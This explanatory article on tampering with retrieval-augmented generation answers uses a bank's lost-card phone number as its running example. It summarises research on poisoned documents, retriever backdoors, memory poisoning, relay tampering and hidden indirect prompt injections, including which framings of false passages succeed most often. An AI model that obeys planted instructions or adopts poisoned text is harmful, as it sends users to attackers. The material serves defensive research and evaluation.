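# Response tampering in RAG systems and how answers are checked before delivery

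## What is response tampering, and where in a RAG system can it happen?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to answer it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) and built the first such systems, which retrieved text from Wikipedia. A language model on its own stores its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers set by training, where a single fact is hard to revise. With RAG, someone can edit a document and the next answer can reflect the change. This is a large part of why companies use RAG for help desks, internal search and web assistants.

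It also means that people other than the operator may be able to reach the text the answer depends on, or the software that carries that text. Response tampering is any deliberate act by an outsider that makes the delivered answer differ from the one an untouched system would give. An "outsider" here is anyone with no authority over what the system answers, which can include a disgruntled employee.

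### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a bank's website which number to call about a lost card. Much of the work behind the answer happened before the customer typed anything.

The bank has gathered its help pages, leaflets and fee tables into a corpus, the collection of documents the system can fetch from. Indexing software has cut each document into passages, the pieces that the system can retrieve separately. (Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.) A neural network called an encoder has then converted every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things.

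When the question arrives, an encoder converts it into an embedding too. The retriever then compares this embedding with those in the index and selects the k passages with the highest scores. The score is usually the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) or the cosine, which is the inner product after scaling both lists to length one. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 and to 10, and the bank uses 5. The score measures how close a passage is to the question in wording and topic, but doesn't account for whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when.

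The system then assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering: the operator's instructions, perhaps some sample questions and answers, the five passages, and the question. The model generates an answer from this context, and the bank's software delivers it to the customer's screen.

In symbols:

a = G(q, R(q, K))

Here q is the question, K the corpus, R the retriever, G the generator (the language model together with its fixed instructions), and a the answer. R(q, K) stands for the passages that the retriever returns, and the retrieval step written out is:

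R(q, K) = the k passages p in K with the largest sim(E(q), E(p))

where E is the encoder and sim the similarity score. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, use almost the same formula but give the generator a third input for the instruction prompt. The shorter version tucks the instructions away inside G, along with any examples and any memory of earlier conversations. It also stops at the moment when the model finishes writing, so the trip from the model to the reader does not appear in it at all. An attacker can use both of the things it omits.

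In the example, the retriever returns five passages from the clean corpus, with similarities of 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.71 (the figures are invented). Four state the number 555-0100. The third-ranked passage is about replacement fees and gives no number. The assistant tells the customer to call 555-0100.

An attacker then gets one page into the corpus, a notice that the lost-card line has changed to 555-0199, a number the attacker answers. The notice directly addresses the customer's question, so it scores 0.86 and ranks first. It displaces the passage that scored 0.71, one of the four with the right number. The context now holds three passages with 555-0100, one with no number, and one announcing the change, and the assistant gives the customer 555-0199. Only the corpus has changed, so the system has computed G(q, R(q, K ∪ {p\*})), where p\* is the planted page. The three remaining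 genuine passages offer limited protection because the corpus would also contain them if the number really had changed last week.

### Five places to change the answer

Planting a page is one of several ways to alter an answer. The table lists the places where somebody can do this, in the order the text passes through them.

| Place | What changes in the formula | Access the attacker needs | In the bank's case |
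|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | K | A way to add or edit one document | A false notice on a page that the bank indexes |
| The retriever | R | Control of the retrieval model before the operator installs it | A downloaded encoder that ranks the wrong pages first |
| The retrieved text | R(q, K), after ranking | Write access to a cache, a document store or the software between retriever and model | The genuine help page, with two digits altered on its way into the context |
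| Examples and memory | Whatever else G reads | Write access to the store, or a text that the assistant will read and save | A sample answer, or a remembered "fact", that contains 555-0199 |
| The channel after generation | a, once G has produced it | A position between the model and the screen | A program that swaps the number in a correct reply |

Tampering with the corpus requires the least access. A poisoned document is one that somebody plants or edits so that the system retrieves it and answers differently. Tran and colleagues describe the realistic case as insert-only access: the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete the existing ones. Who has this access depends on where the documents come from. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists anyone who edits Wikipedia, anyone who runs a website that the system collects, and, for a private corpus, an insider. It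 cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A bank that indexes only its own pages has far fewer potential attackers, but it still has some. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) presents a catalogue of risks that adjusts to a system's configuration. In that catalogue, a purely internal supply of documents makes corpus poisoning less likely but does not rule it out.

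Tampering with the retriever takes more preparation but requires no access to the bank's systems. Developers often download a retrieval model from a public hub such as Hugging Face. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes a doctored model there and waits for a developer to install it. The model performs normally on every question except the targeted ones. This attack also relies on harmful material in the corpus. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows that a compromised retriever can make answers worse even when nobody has tampered with the corpus.

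An attacker inside the serving software can rewrite passages after the retriever has picked them, without changing the corpus or the retriever. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) measured the effect on a small system that used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, told to answer using only three retrieved passages. A script altered the passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. Among the cases the model had got right with clean passages, the share it no longer got right was 0.4% with no passage altered, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with all three.

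Many of those failures seem to be refusals rather than false answers. With all three passages altered, the model declined to commit to an answer in 62.9% of runs, while only 15.2% of its answers repeated something the script had inserted. The test is small, with 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval around the 72.0% runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The direction of the effect looks reliable, but the exact rates would probably differ in another system.

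Fasolino's control runs are perhaps more informative, because they suggest why altered text influences answers so strongly. When the model answered closed-book, meaning without any retrieved passages, and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% of the answers right, against 77.6% with clean passages. (The two conditions used different instructions, so the gap is only a rough guide.) But when the model received three true passages on an unrelated subject, under the usual instruction, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could evidently produce many of the answers itself. The instruction had already kept the model from using its own knowledge, so the altered text did not have to override it. A bank's phone number may well be absent from the training data anyway, in which case the model has no knowledge of its own to use.

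Besides passages, many systems add in-context examples to the context, which are sample questions and answers for the model to imitate, and some keep a memory that carries notes from one conversation into the next. An attacker who can write to either store can change the answer. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) dismisses direct access to memory as an impractical assumption, since the attacker would need the user's credentials. The indirect route requires far less access. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the system writes to memory from the record of each session when it ends, then retrieves from that memory before the next session. A planted text that the assistant reads once can therefore enter the record, pass into memory and come back in later sessions without further effort from the attacker.

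*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents and web pages could make an assistant store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. These figures cover only storage; the memory must still come up later and influence a reply. The attack uses indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if the user or operator had given them. RAG makes this attack easier because, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, the system automatically puts retrieved documents into the prompt and the model may treat them as trusted.

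The last place where tampering can happen is between the model and the reader. An application may reach its model through a relay, a service that passes messages between the application and the model provider and can read them in plain text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes how the relay decrypts traffic between its two separately encrypted connections, so encryption does not stop it from editing a reply. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) considers a malicious browser plug-in that rewrites the response when it arrives. Overviews of RAG security tend to leave out attacks at this point. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works and divides the pipeline into six stages, the last of which delivers the response, yet none of its four attack surfaces is at that stage. It covers only attacks that work through external knowledge. That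 scope is reasonable for a survey, but an operator who used it as a checklist would miss the relay.

### Tampering, hallucination, honest error and stale documents

Suppose a customer reads "Call 555-0199 to report a lost card." There are at least four ways for that sentence to have come about.

The model may have hallucinated the number, that is, produced it without support from any passage. Someone at the bank may have mistyped it on a help page, and the system repeated the error. The number may have been right until 2023 and still appear in a leaflet that nobody withdrew. Or an attacker may have planted it. In all four cases, the customer sees and dials the same wrong number.

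The four cases differ in whether a passage contained the number and, if so, who wrote that passage, when, and with what intention. The answer includes none of this information. Checking the passages helps a little, since a hallucinated number will usually appear in none of them, while the number from the typing error, the old leaflet or the planted notice will appear in one. But if the attacker changed the reply in the channel, no passage will contain the number either, so the case looks like hallucination.

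Planted text does not have to look odd. Xu, Zhang and colleagues observe that recent poisoned passages are fluent and fit the corpus they enter, while many defences still assume that poisoned text stands out. Hesitation in the answer is also an ambiguous sign of tampering. In Fasolino's runs, the model refused more often as more passages carried false text, but it also refused every time when the passages were merely irrelevant. And 57.6% of the answers that repeated an inserted falsehood also declined to commit, so a refusal did not mean that the model had rejected the false text.

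Tampering is defined by how an answer differs from what an untouched system would have said, not by whether the answer is true. If the bank's own pages are out of date and an outsider slips in a correction, the outsider has tampered with the answer even though the change improved it. An untouched system can also be badly wrong. Testing for tampering is therefore different from testing for truth, although both tests would catch the false notice in the bank's case.

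### What a check can compare, and how to count its mistakes

An output check is a test that the system runs on a generated answer before the reader sees it. The output has comparatively little protection. In the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, 3 of the 12 risks to the output have no documented countermeasure, a higher share than for anything else they list as worth protecting.

An answer's text does not show how it was produced, so a check has to compare it with something else. The most readily available comparison is with the retrieved passages, and the degree to which they support the answer's claims is called its groundedness. A check can also compare the answer with other documents on the same subject, or run the model again with different passages or none and see whether the answer changes. For some answers, the operator can write explicit rules, such as requiring any phone number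 to appear in the bank's official register. A filter can also check the answer against a content policy, which lists what the assistant must never output.

The remaining option is a signature, which is a value that the provider computes from the text with a secret key. The recipient can use it to verify that the text came from the provider and has not been changed since, but not that it is true. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) describes an attacker who alters the question on its way to the model, so that the provider returns a false answer with a valid signature.

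Three rates measure how well attacks and checks work. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues calculate it as a share of the targeted questions. The miss rate is the share of tampered items that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of untampered items that a check wrongly flags.

Attack success rate and miss rate have different denominators. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions put to a bank's RAG system and gets the desired answer to 90 of them, an attack success rate of 90%. The bank then adds a check that stops 60 of those 90 answers. The miss rate is 30 out of 90, or one third, and the attack success rate falls to 30 out of 100, or 30%. Neither rate measures how many ordinary customers the check inconveniences. The bank has to run the check on clean traffic to find that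 out, and if it holds back 20 of 1,000 untampered answers, the false-positive rate is 2%. A check that blocked every answer would have a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%.

Miss rates also depend on what is being counted, since some checks judge passages and others judge finished answers. A 5% miss rate on passages is not comparable with a 5% miss rate on answers, because a single missed passage may change the reply or may have no effect. Abstention, where the assistant declines to answer, also causes confusion. If an attack meant to produce a particular false number only makes the assistant refuse, the customer with the missing card still has nobody to call. The attack success rate counts that refusal as a failed attack, while Fasolino's rate would count it as a successful one.

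## How does a false document change the answer?

The bank's planted notice had to clear two hurdles. The retriever had to rank it among the five passages closest to the question, and the model then had to prefer its number to the one in three genuine passages. Zou and colleagues made these hurdles the two design conditions of PoisonedRAG, an attack that later studies use as a baseline. With p\* for the planted passage and a\* for the answer the attacker wants, the conditions are:

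retrieval condition: p\* is in R(q, K ∪ {p\*})

generation condition: G(q, {p\*}) = a\*

The generation condition requires the planted passage to produce the false answer when it is the only passage the model reads. In practice, the model will also read other passages, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker assumes that a passage that produces the false answer alone will often do so alongside others.

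A false document must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question scores very high on similarity but contains no answer for the model to give. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts. The first gets the passage retrieved and, in the simplest version, is a copy of the target question. The second is a text of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports the false answer.

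Zou and colleagues tested the two parts of the planted passages separately on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with a Wikipedia corpus. With the retrieval part alone, the retriever returned every planted passage, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions. With the false text alone, the retriever returned 48% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. With both parts, it succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia-based set, the attack succeeded on every question with the false text alone, so a text on the right subject is sometimes retrieved without any special preparation.

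### Five planted passages per question

The main experiment used three corpora: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million, from web pages). For each corpus, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. The attacker could not inspect or query the retriever or the model.

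With five retrieved passages and Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, it ranged from 88% to 99%. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters made no consistent difference. The rates were still between 94% and 100% with a larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

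Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the attack had not targeted. The retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and no answer changed. An operator who checks the assistant with a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

These success rates describe a rather extreme situation, because an attacker who plants five passages against a system that retrieves five can fill the entire context. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. The bank's case is closer to a second experiment, which varied how many of the five passages in the context were planted. The table gives the attack success rates with PaLM 2.

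| Question set | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

So a single planted passage among four genuine ones still produced the attacker's answer about half the time.

The reported success rate slightly overstates the attack's effect because it counts any answer that contains the false answer as a string of text. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. Some planted texts set their claim in an "alternate universe", and GPT-4 could repeat the false name with that qualification and then give the real one. Without the attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so at least 27 of the 97 successes were on questions it already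 got wrong.

Some attacks failed because of the planted text itself. One passage claimed that chemists had renamed the acetate ion the sulfate ion. Given this passage, GPT-3.5 answered "acetate ion", which was correct. Zou and colleagues concluded that such passages would work better if they left out the right answer. Later work found that the effect depends on how the passage mentions the right answer.

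### One document that explains the disagreement

An attacker who can edit only one help page would struggle to insert five coordinated texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which uses one text per question. It frames the false answer as an update, so the correct answer appears to come from older sources and the attacker's from newer ones. Another one-document attack, AuthChain, attributes the false answer to invented experts and institutions. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared both with their own attack, which states the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason why people used to believe it.

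Suppose a planted page gives the lost-card number as 555-0199, while three genuine passages give the real one. The model has no reason to favor the planted page. If the page also says that the number has changed, the model has a reason, because the genuine passages now look out of date. An invented authority works differently, by making one source look more authoritative than the others.

A false document can change the answer even when the model is working as intended. Operators choose RAG partly so that a new document can override what the model learned in training. Without this, an assistant could not tell customers about a genuine change of number. Zhurekbay and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often followed retrieved text over their own knowledge when the text was coherent and sounded authoritative.

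To find out which part of the passage made it effective, the researchers removed or altered one part at a time and averaged the results over four models. The full passage succeeded on 79.0% of targets in Natural Questions, 76.8% in HotpotQA and 70.2% in MS-MARCO. Removing the denial caused the largest drop on every set, to 58.5%, 64.2% and 52.0%. When the passage corrected "earlier reports" without naming the right answer, its success rate was 7 to 12 points lower than when it named the answer. This is compatible with the acetate ion result, which seems to show the opposite, because a passing mention of the right answer makes the model more likely to give it, whereas mentioning the answer and explaining it away makes the model less likely to do so.

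The main comparison covered eight models. In each test, the attacker planted one document of at most 100 words, and the system retrieved five passages. The researchers kept only questions that the system answered correctly without the planted document, 100 from each of the three sets. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the sets.

| Model | Bare claim (PoisonedRAG) | Invented authorities (AuthChain) | Update (CorruptRAG) | Denial of the right answer (DenialRAG) |
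|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

On the small models at the top, an explicit denial is the strongest of the four framings. On GPT-5.5 it does no better than a bare claim, while the update framing still succeeds on 79% of questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model that learned the right answer in training can check a flat contradiction against it, but can't check in the same way whether the answer has changed since then, because the old fact and the claimed new one can both be true of their own time. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation directly, but the results fit it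 well.

A newer model is not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all four framings.

Each figure in this table is based on 300 questions, so small differences mean little. The scoring also counts any answer that contains the false value, even if the answer rejects it. This could inflate the rates for the update and denial framings in particular, because those passages give the model both answers and encourage it to discuss them.

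*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these devices in one document. The document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and reports that several authorities now agree on the new one. On four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. For every model and question set, it either matched the best rival attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points.

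These results are much weaker evidence about whether planted documents are retrieved than about whether they change the answer once retrieved. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages, instead of the full 2.7 million, alongside all 100 planted documents, so close to half of the index was planted. They warn against reading the results as retrieval over the complete collections. The same DeepSeek model also wrote the planted documents and judged whether the answers had adopted their claims.

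### When the attacker doesn't know the question

All of these attacks start from a known question, but the attacker won't know how a real customer will word it. The customer might ask "what number do I call about a lost card?" or "my wallet's gone, who do I ring?" In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues rephrased the target questions before retrieval, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%, so the planted passages usually still worked.

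In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker no longer needs to know the user's question in advance. The attacker picks a fact to falsify in a genuine document. A language model then invents questions people might ask about that fact, writing as six kinds of searcher, including a novice, a critic and an expert. The attack works the subject matter of those questions into a false version of the document. Finally, a program repeatedly revises the text, using the attacker's own retriever and model as stand-ins for the unknown ones in the target system.

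The invented questions are a sample of what users might ask. If the document lies close to most of them in the embedding space, it will probably lie close to the real question too. The researchers tested this with questions that the attack had never used, running 1,000 trials on each of three sets of long documents. In each trial, they planted one document in a system that retrieved five documents with a Qwen embedding model and generated its answer with GPT-4o mini.

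| Documents | Retriever returned the planted one | Attacker's answer when it did | Attacker's answer in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical literature) | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe (dated events) | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The success rates that Chen and colleagues report appear to count only trials in which the retriever returned the document. On BioASQ, their 78.34% matches 593 successes in 757 such trials. The last column multiplies the success rate by the retrieval rate to give the chance that a user receives the false answer.

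FinQA stands out. Its questions rely on figures from company reports, which a model is unlikely to have memorised, so the model may have had little knowledge that contradicted the planted figures.

The attack is much weaker when one document has to falsify many facts. The same multiplication then gives overall rates of about 19% on BioASQ, 17% on FinQA and 16% on TiEBe. On TiEBe, the retriever still returned the document in 89.7% of trials, but the model seldom adopted the particular falsehood.

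In Chen and colleagues' BioASQ test, retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 barely changed the attack's overall success rate, which was 59.7% with 20 and 59.3% with 5. Retrieving more passages adds genuine text that might outweigh the planted document, and in trials where that document was retrieved, the success rate did fall from 78.3% to 62.8%. But the longer list also included the planted document more often, in 95.1% of trials instead of 75.7%.

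Retrieving more passages can help when the planted ones would reach the context anyway. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's five passages already filled the context, and Zou and colleagues found that retrieving 50 passages cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 41%. A passage that explains the disagreement seems harder to dilute. When Zhurekbay and colleagues placed one denial passage among 19 genuine ones, it succeeded on 93% of questions with Mistral-7B and 83% with Llama 3.1 8B. Its position in the context made hardly any difference.

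### Retrieved text against the model's own knowledge

Fasolino's experiment tests the generation condition alone, because its script altered passages that the retriever had already selected. Altering all three passages eliminated 72.0% of the model's right answers, but far fewer answers repeated an inserted falsehood. The share was 10.8% with one passage altered, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three. It probably fell with three because the model refused to answer more often, which left fewer answers that could repeat a falsehood.

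Those rates are well below the 44% to 54% that Zou and colleagues obtained with one planted passage out of five. The two systems differ too much for a strict comparison, but the quality of the false text is a likely cause of the difference. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write passages that answered the target question. Fasolino's script made substitutions by rule, so an edit could miss the detail needed to answer the question or leave the passage contradicting itself. In one run the model answered that, according to the context, the Eiffel Tower was in "Madrid, Germany". Fasolino expects that an attacker who used a model to write consistent passages would remove such signs of tampering.

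The kind of edit also affected what the model repeated. Swapped names and swapped numbers each appeared in 15.2% of answers, but inserted negations appeared in only 1.1%. The scoring was based on explicit negative wording and could miss a reversed meaning, so the 1.1% figure is a lower bound. Still, the model copied swapped values fairly often, and replacing a real phone number with a false one is the same kind of edit.

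These figures come from a second attempt at the study. In the first, the formula for the number of passages to alter could never return zero, so the supposedly clean baseline contained one altered passage. Fasolino withdrew that baseline and three claims based on the old analysis, including a ranking of which edits did the most damage. The new run produced 1,911 answers and has a convincing control, because in 418 cases the script found nothing to alter and the model read clean text under otherwise identical conditions. The 0.4% loss with no passage altered comes from these cases.

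The rebuilt experiment has weaknesses besides its small set of questions. The script often failed to make the requested edits, and only 105 runs had all three passages altered. Fasolino also wrote ten of the passages in the index, because many of the original passages were too terse to support an answer. No human checked the automatic scoring against a sample of answers.

The experiment's clearest result is still the effect of the instruction to answer only from the context. The model followed it so strictly that, with clean retrieval, it failed eight questions it could answer with no passages. For example, when asked without passages which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers, but when retrieval didn't supply a useful passage, it replied "Not enough information". Operators give this instruction to prevent hallucination, and it probably does, but it also stops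 the model from using its own knowledge, the one source of information that an attacker who edits documents cannot change. The prompt in PoisonedRAG's experiments similarly told the model to answer from the retrieved texts and to say when it could not find the answer there.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the opposite approach with two published methods. InstructRAG, as they applied it, adds instructions to treat retrieved text sceptically. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. The update framing had succeeded on 84% of questions with GPT-5.2. The sceptical instructions cut that rate to 24%, and reconciliation cut it to 6%.

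The benefit depended heavily on the model. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 77% to 72% under the sceptical instructions and to 51% under reconciliation. The sceptical instructions worked well for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash, but reconciliation barely helped DeepSeek, lowering its rate from 52% to 49%. The comparison did not include GPT-5.5.

It also used questions from public benchmarks, whose answers a large model has often seen in training, so the model often has a remembered answer to reconcile with the documents. Fasolino's questions were likewise about well-known people and places, and Fasolino leaves open how a model would behave on facts outside its training data. The bank's model may have no memory of 555-0100 to compare with the planted notice. Sceptical instructions might still make it hesitate, but it would then have the same reason to hesitate over a genuine notice when the number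 really changed.

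## How do planted instructions and planted examples change the answer?

The bank's planted notice changed the answer by making a false claim. An attacker could instead edit the genuine lost-card page, leaving the correct number, 555-0100, in place but adding an instruction for any assistant that reads the page to give customers 555-0199. The instruction is in text the same colour as the background, so human readers still see only true information. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the customer still calls the attacker.

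Planting instructions in text that a model retrieves is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls it agent hijacking, because much of the concern is about agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails as well as answer questions.

### Commands and data in one stream of text

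The attack is possible because the model receives everything as a single text. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write the step that builds this text as:

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

Here I is the user's request, f(I) is the application's version of that request, C is the external content, and T is the template that arranges the parts. The model reads only P. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can accept a query through one input and a customer's name through another, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Templates label the passages, and developers train models to prioritize the operator's text, but the model has to learn what the labels mean and can get it wrong.

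A planted instruction works differently from a planted false fact. The model weighs a false fact against the other passages, which is why a bare false claim among four genuine passages succeeded only about half the time in the PoisonedRAG experiments. An instruction changes the model's task. Even when four passages agree on 555-0100 and nothing in the context contradicts them, the model can still follow a planted instruction to output 555-0199.

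The attacker doesn't have to write the false answer. Greshake and colleagues planted an instruction to summarise search results incorrectly, and the model generated the errors itself.

Training is also likely to work better against planted instructions than against planted facts. A model could ignore every instruction in a retrieved help page without knowing anything about banking, because a help page has no authority to give the assistant orders. But it can't ignore every fact in the page, since the purpose of retrieval is to supply facts.

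### The first demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. The assistant could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser, where it read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the page's code as comments, which browsers don't display, and the model followed the instructions.

Some of these instructions changed how the assistant found and reported information. It could produce wrong summaries, or slant its answers to fit a political persona described in the hidden text, even on topics the text never mentioned. It could also run more searches for evidence supporting the planted claim. In most cases, the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known type of forbidden prompt, but it accepted the same kind of prompt from a web page.

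These were demonstrations, without success rates. They established that the attack worked on a public product, but not how often it would work.

### BIPIA and the more capable models

Yi and colleagues built BIPIA, a benchmark that measures how often models follow instructions planted in external content. Its five tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising news articles. The researchers wrote 250 malicious instructions of 50 types for these tasks. Some were unrelated to the user's request, some were meant to alter the answer, and others served a specific goal, such as promoting a fake antivirus program. They inserted each instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the external content, which gave 86,250 test prompts.

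All 25 models followed some of the planted instructions. The average attack success rate was 11.8%, and the two most capable models had the highest rates, GPT-4 at 31.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo at 26.2%. On questions about web pages, the task closest to the bank's, GPT-4 followed 27.9% of the instructions. These rates don't account for retrieval, because the malicious text was already in the model's input.

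Across the 25 models, text attacks succeeded more often on models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models (the correlation was 0.66). Yi and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following malicious ones. The relationship was loose, since WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating but followed only 0.5% of the instructions planted in web pages. The success rate of code attacks did not correlate with the rating.

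Placement also mattered, with instructions at the end of the content working best. Summarisation was more vulnerable than the other text tasks. Its template ended with the external content, while the others ended with the user's question. Instructions that altered the answer to the user's question also worked better than irrelevant ones. This increases the risk for the bank, because replacing one phone number with another still fits the customer's request.

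Yi and colleagues suggested that planted instructions work because models can't reliably tell information from instructions and haven't learned to ignore instructions in external content. Their defences target both causes. One, which needs access only to the prompt, moves the external content into an earlier turn of the conversation and adds a reminder not to obey it. With GPT-4, this lowered the attack success rate from 31.0% to 20.6%. The other retrains the model with special markers around external content and examples of correct behaviour. With Vicuna-7B, a small open model, this lowered the rate from 12.4% to 0.5%, even on types of attack absent from the training data.

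Removing the separation between content and request did more harm than removing the reminder, which supports the idea that the main difficulty is telling content and request apart. But the attacks in the test were fixed in advance, so a low success rate doesn't show how well the retrained model would resist an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Injection rates in 2026

The models tested in BIPIA are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection. Many developers publish their results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes injection tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on an indirect-injection benchmark, which give the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

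| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.998^15 of the time, or about 3.0%. The measured rate for 15 attempts is lower, probably because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. The number of attempts matters for the bank because an attacker who can edit a page every night gets 15 attempts in about two weeks.

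Anthropic measured its competitors here, and OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), Sol failed on 0.05% of attempts by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find successful injections. These were direct injections, however, and OpenAI had trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. The 0.05% is therefore a rate per attempt against a familiar attacker, while the 20.0% allows 15 attempts by an attacker OpenAI didn't choose. Both figures can be correct, but the 20.0% is closer to the bank's situation.

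GPT-Red was far more effective against an older model, GPT-5.1, where it succeeded on 84% of indirect-injection scenarios. Human attackers succeeded on only a small share of the same scenarios, so a success rate measured with human attackers can understate what an automated attacker would achieve.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. With extended reasoning switched on, 31.5% of attacks succeeded without the additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios and describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A bank that runs the same model in its own help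 assistant may not have those safeguards.

Results in independent tests vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, again with up to 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron's weakness is relevant because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and banks and other organisations with confidential documents have good reason to run such a model on their own machines.

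No developer can yet claim complete protection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security, analyses a public competition in indirect injection. In it, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model gave way to some of them. The competition tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is also what someone who swaps a phone number needs to do.

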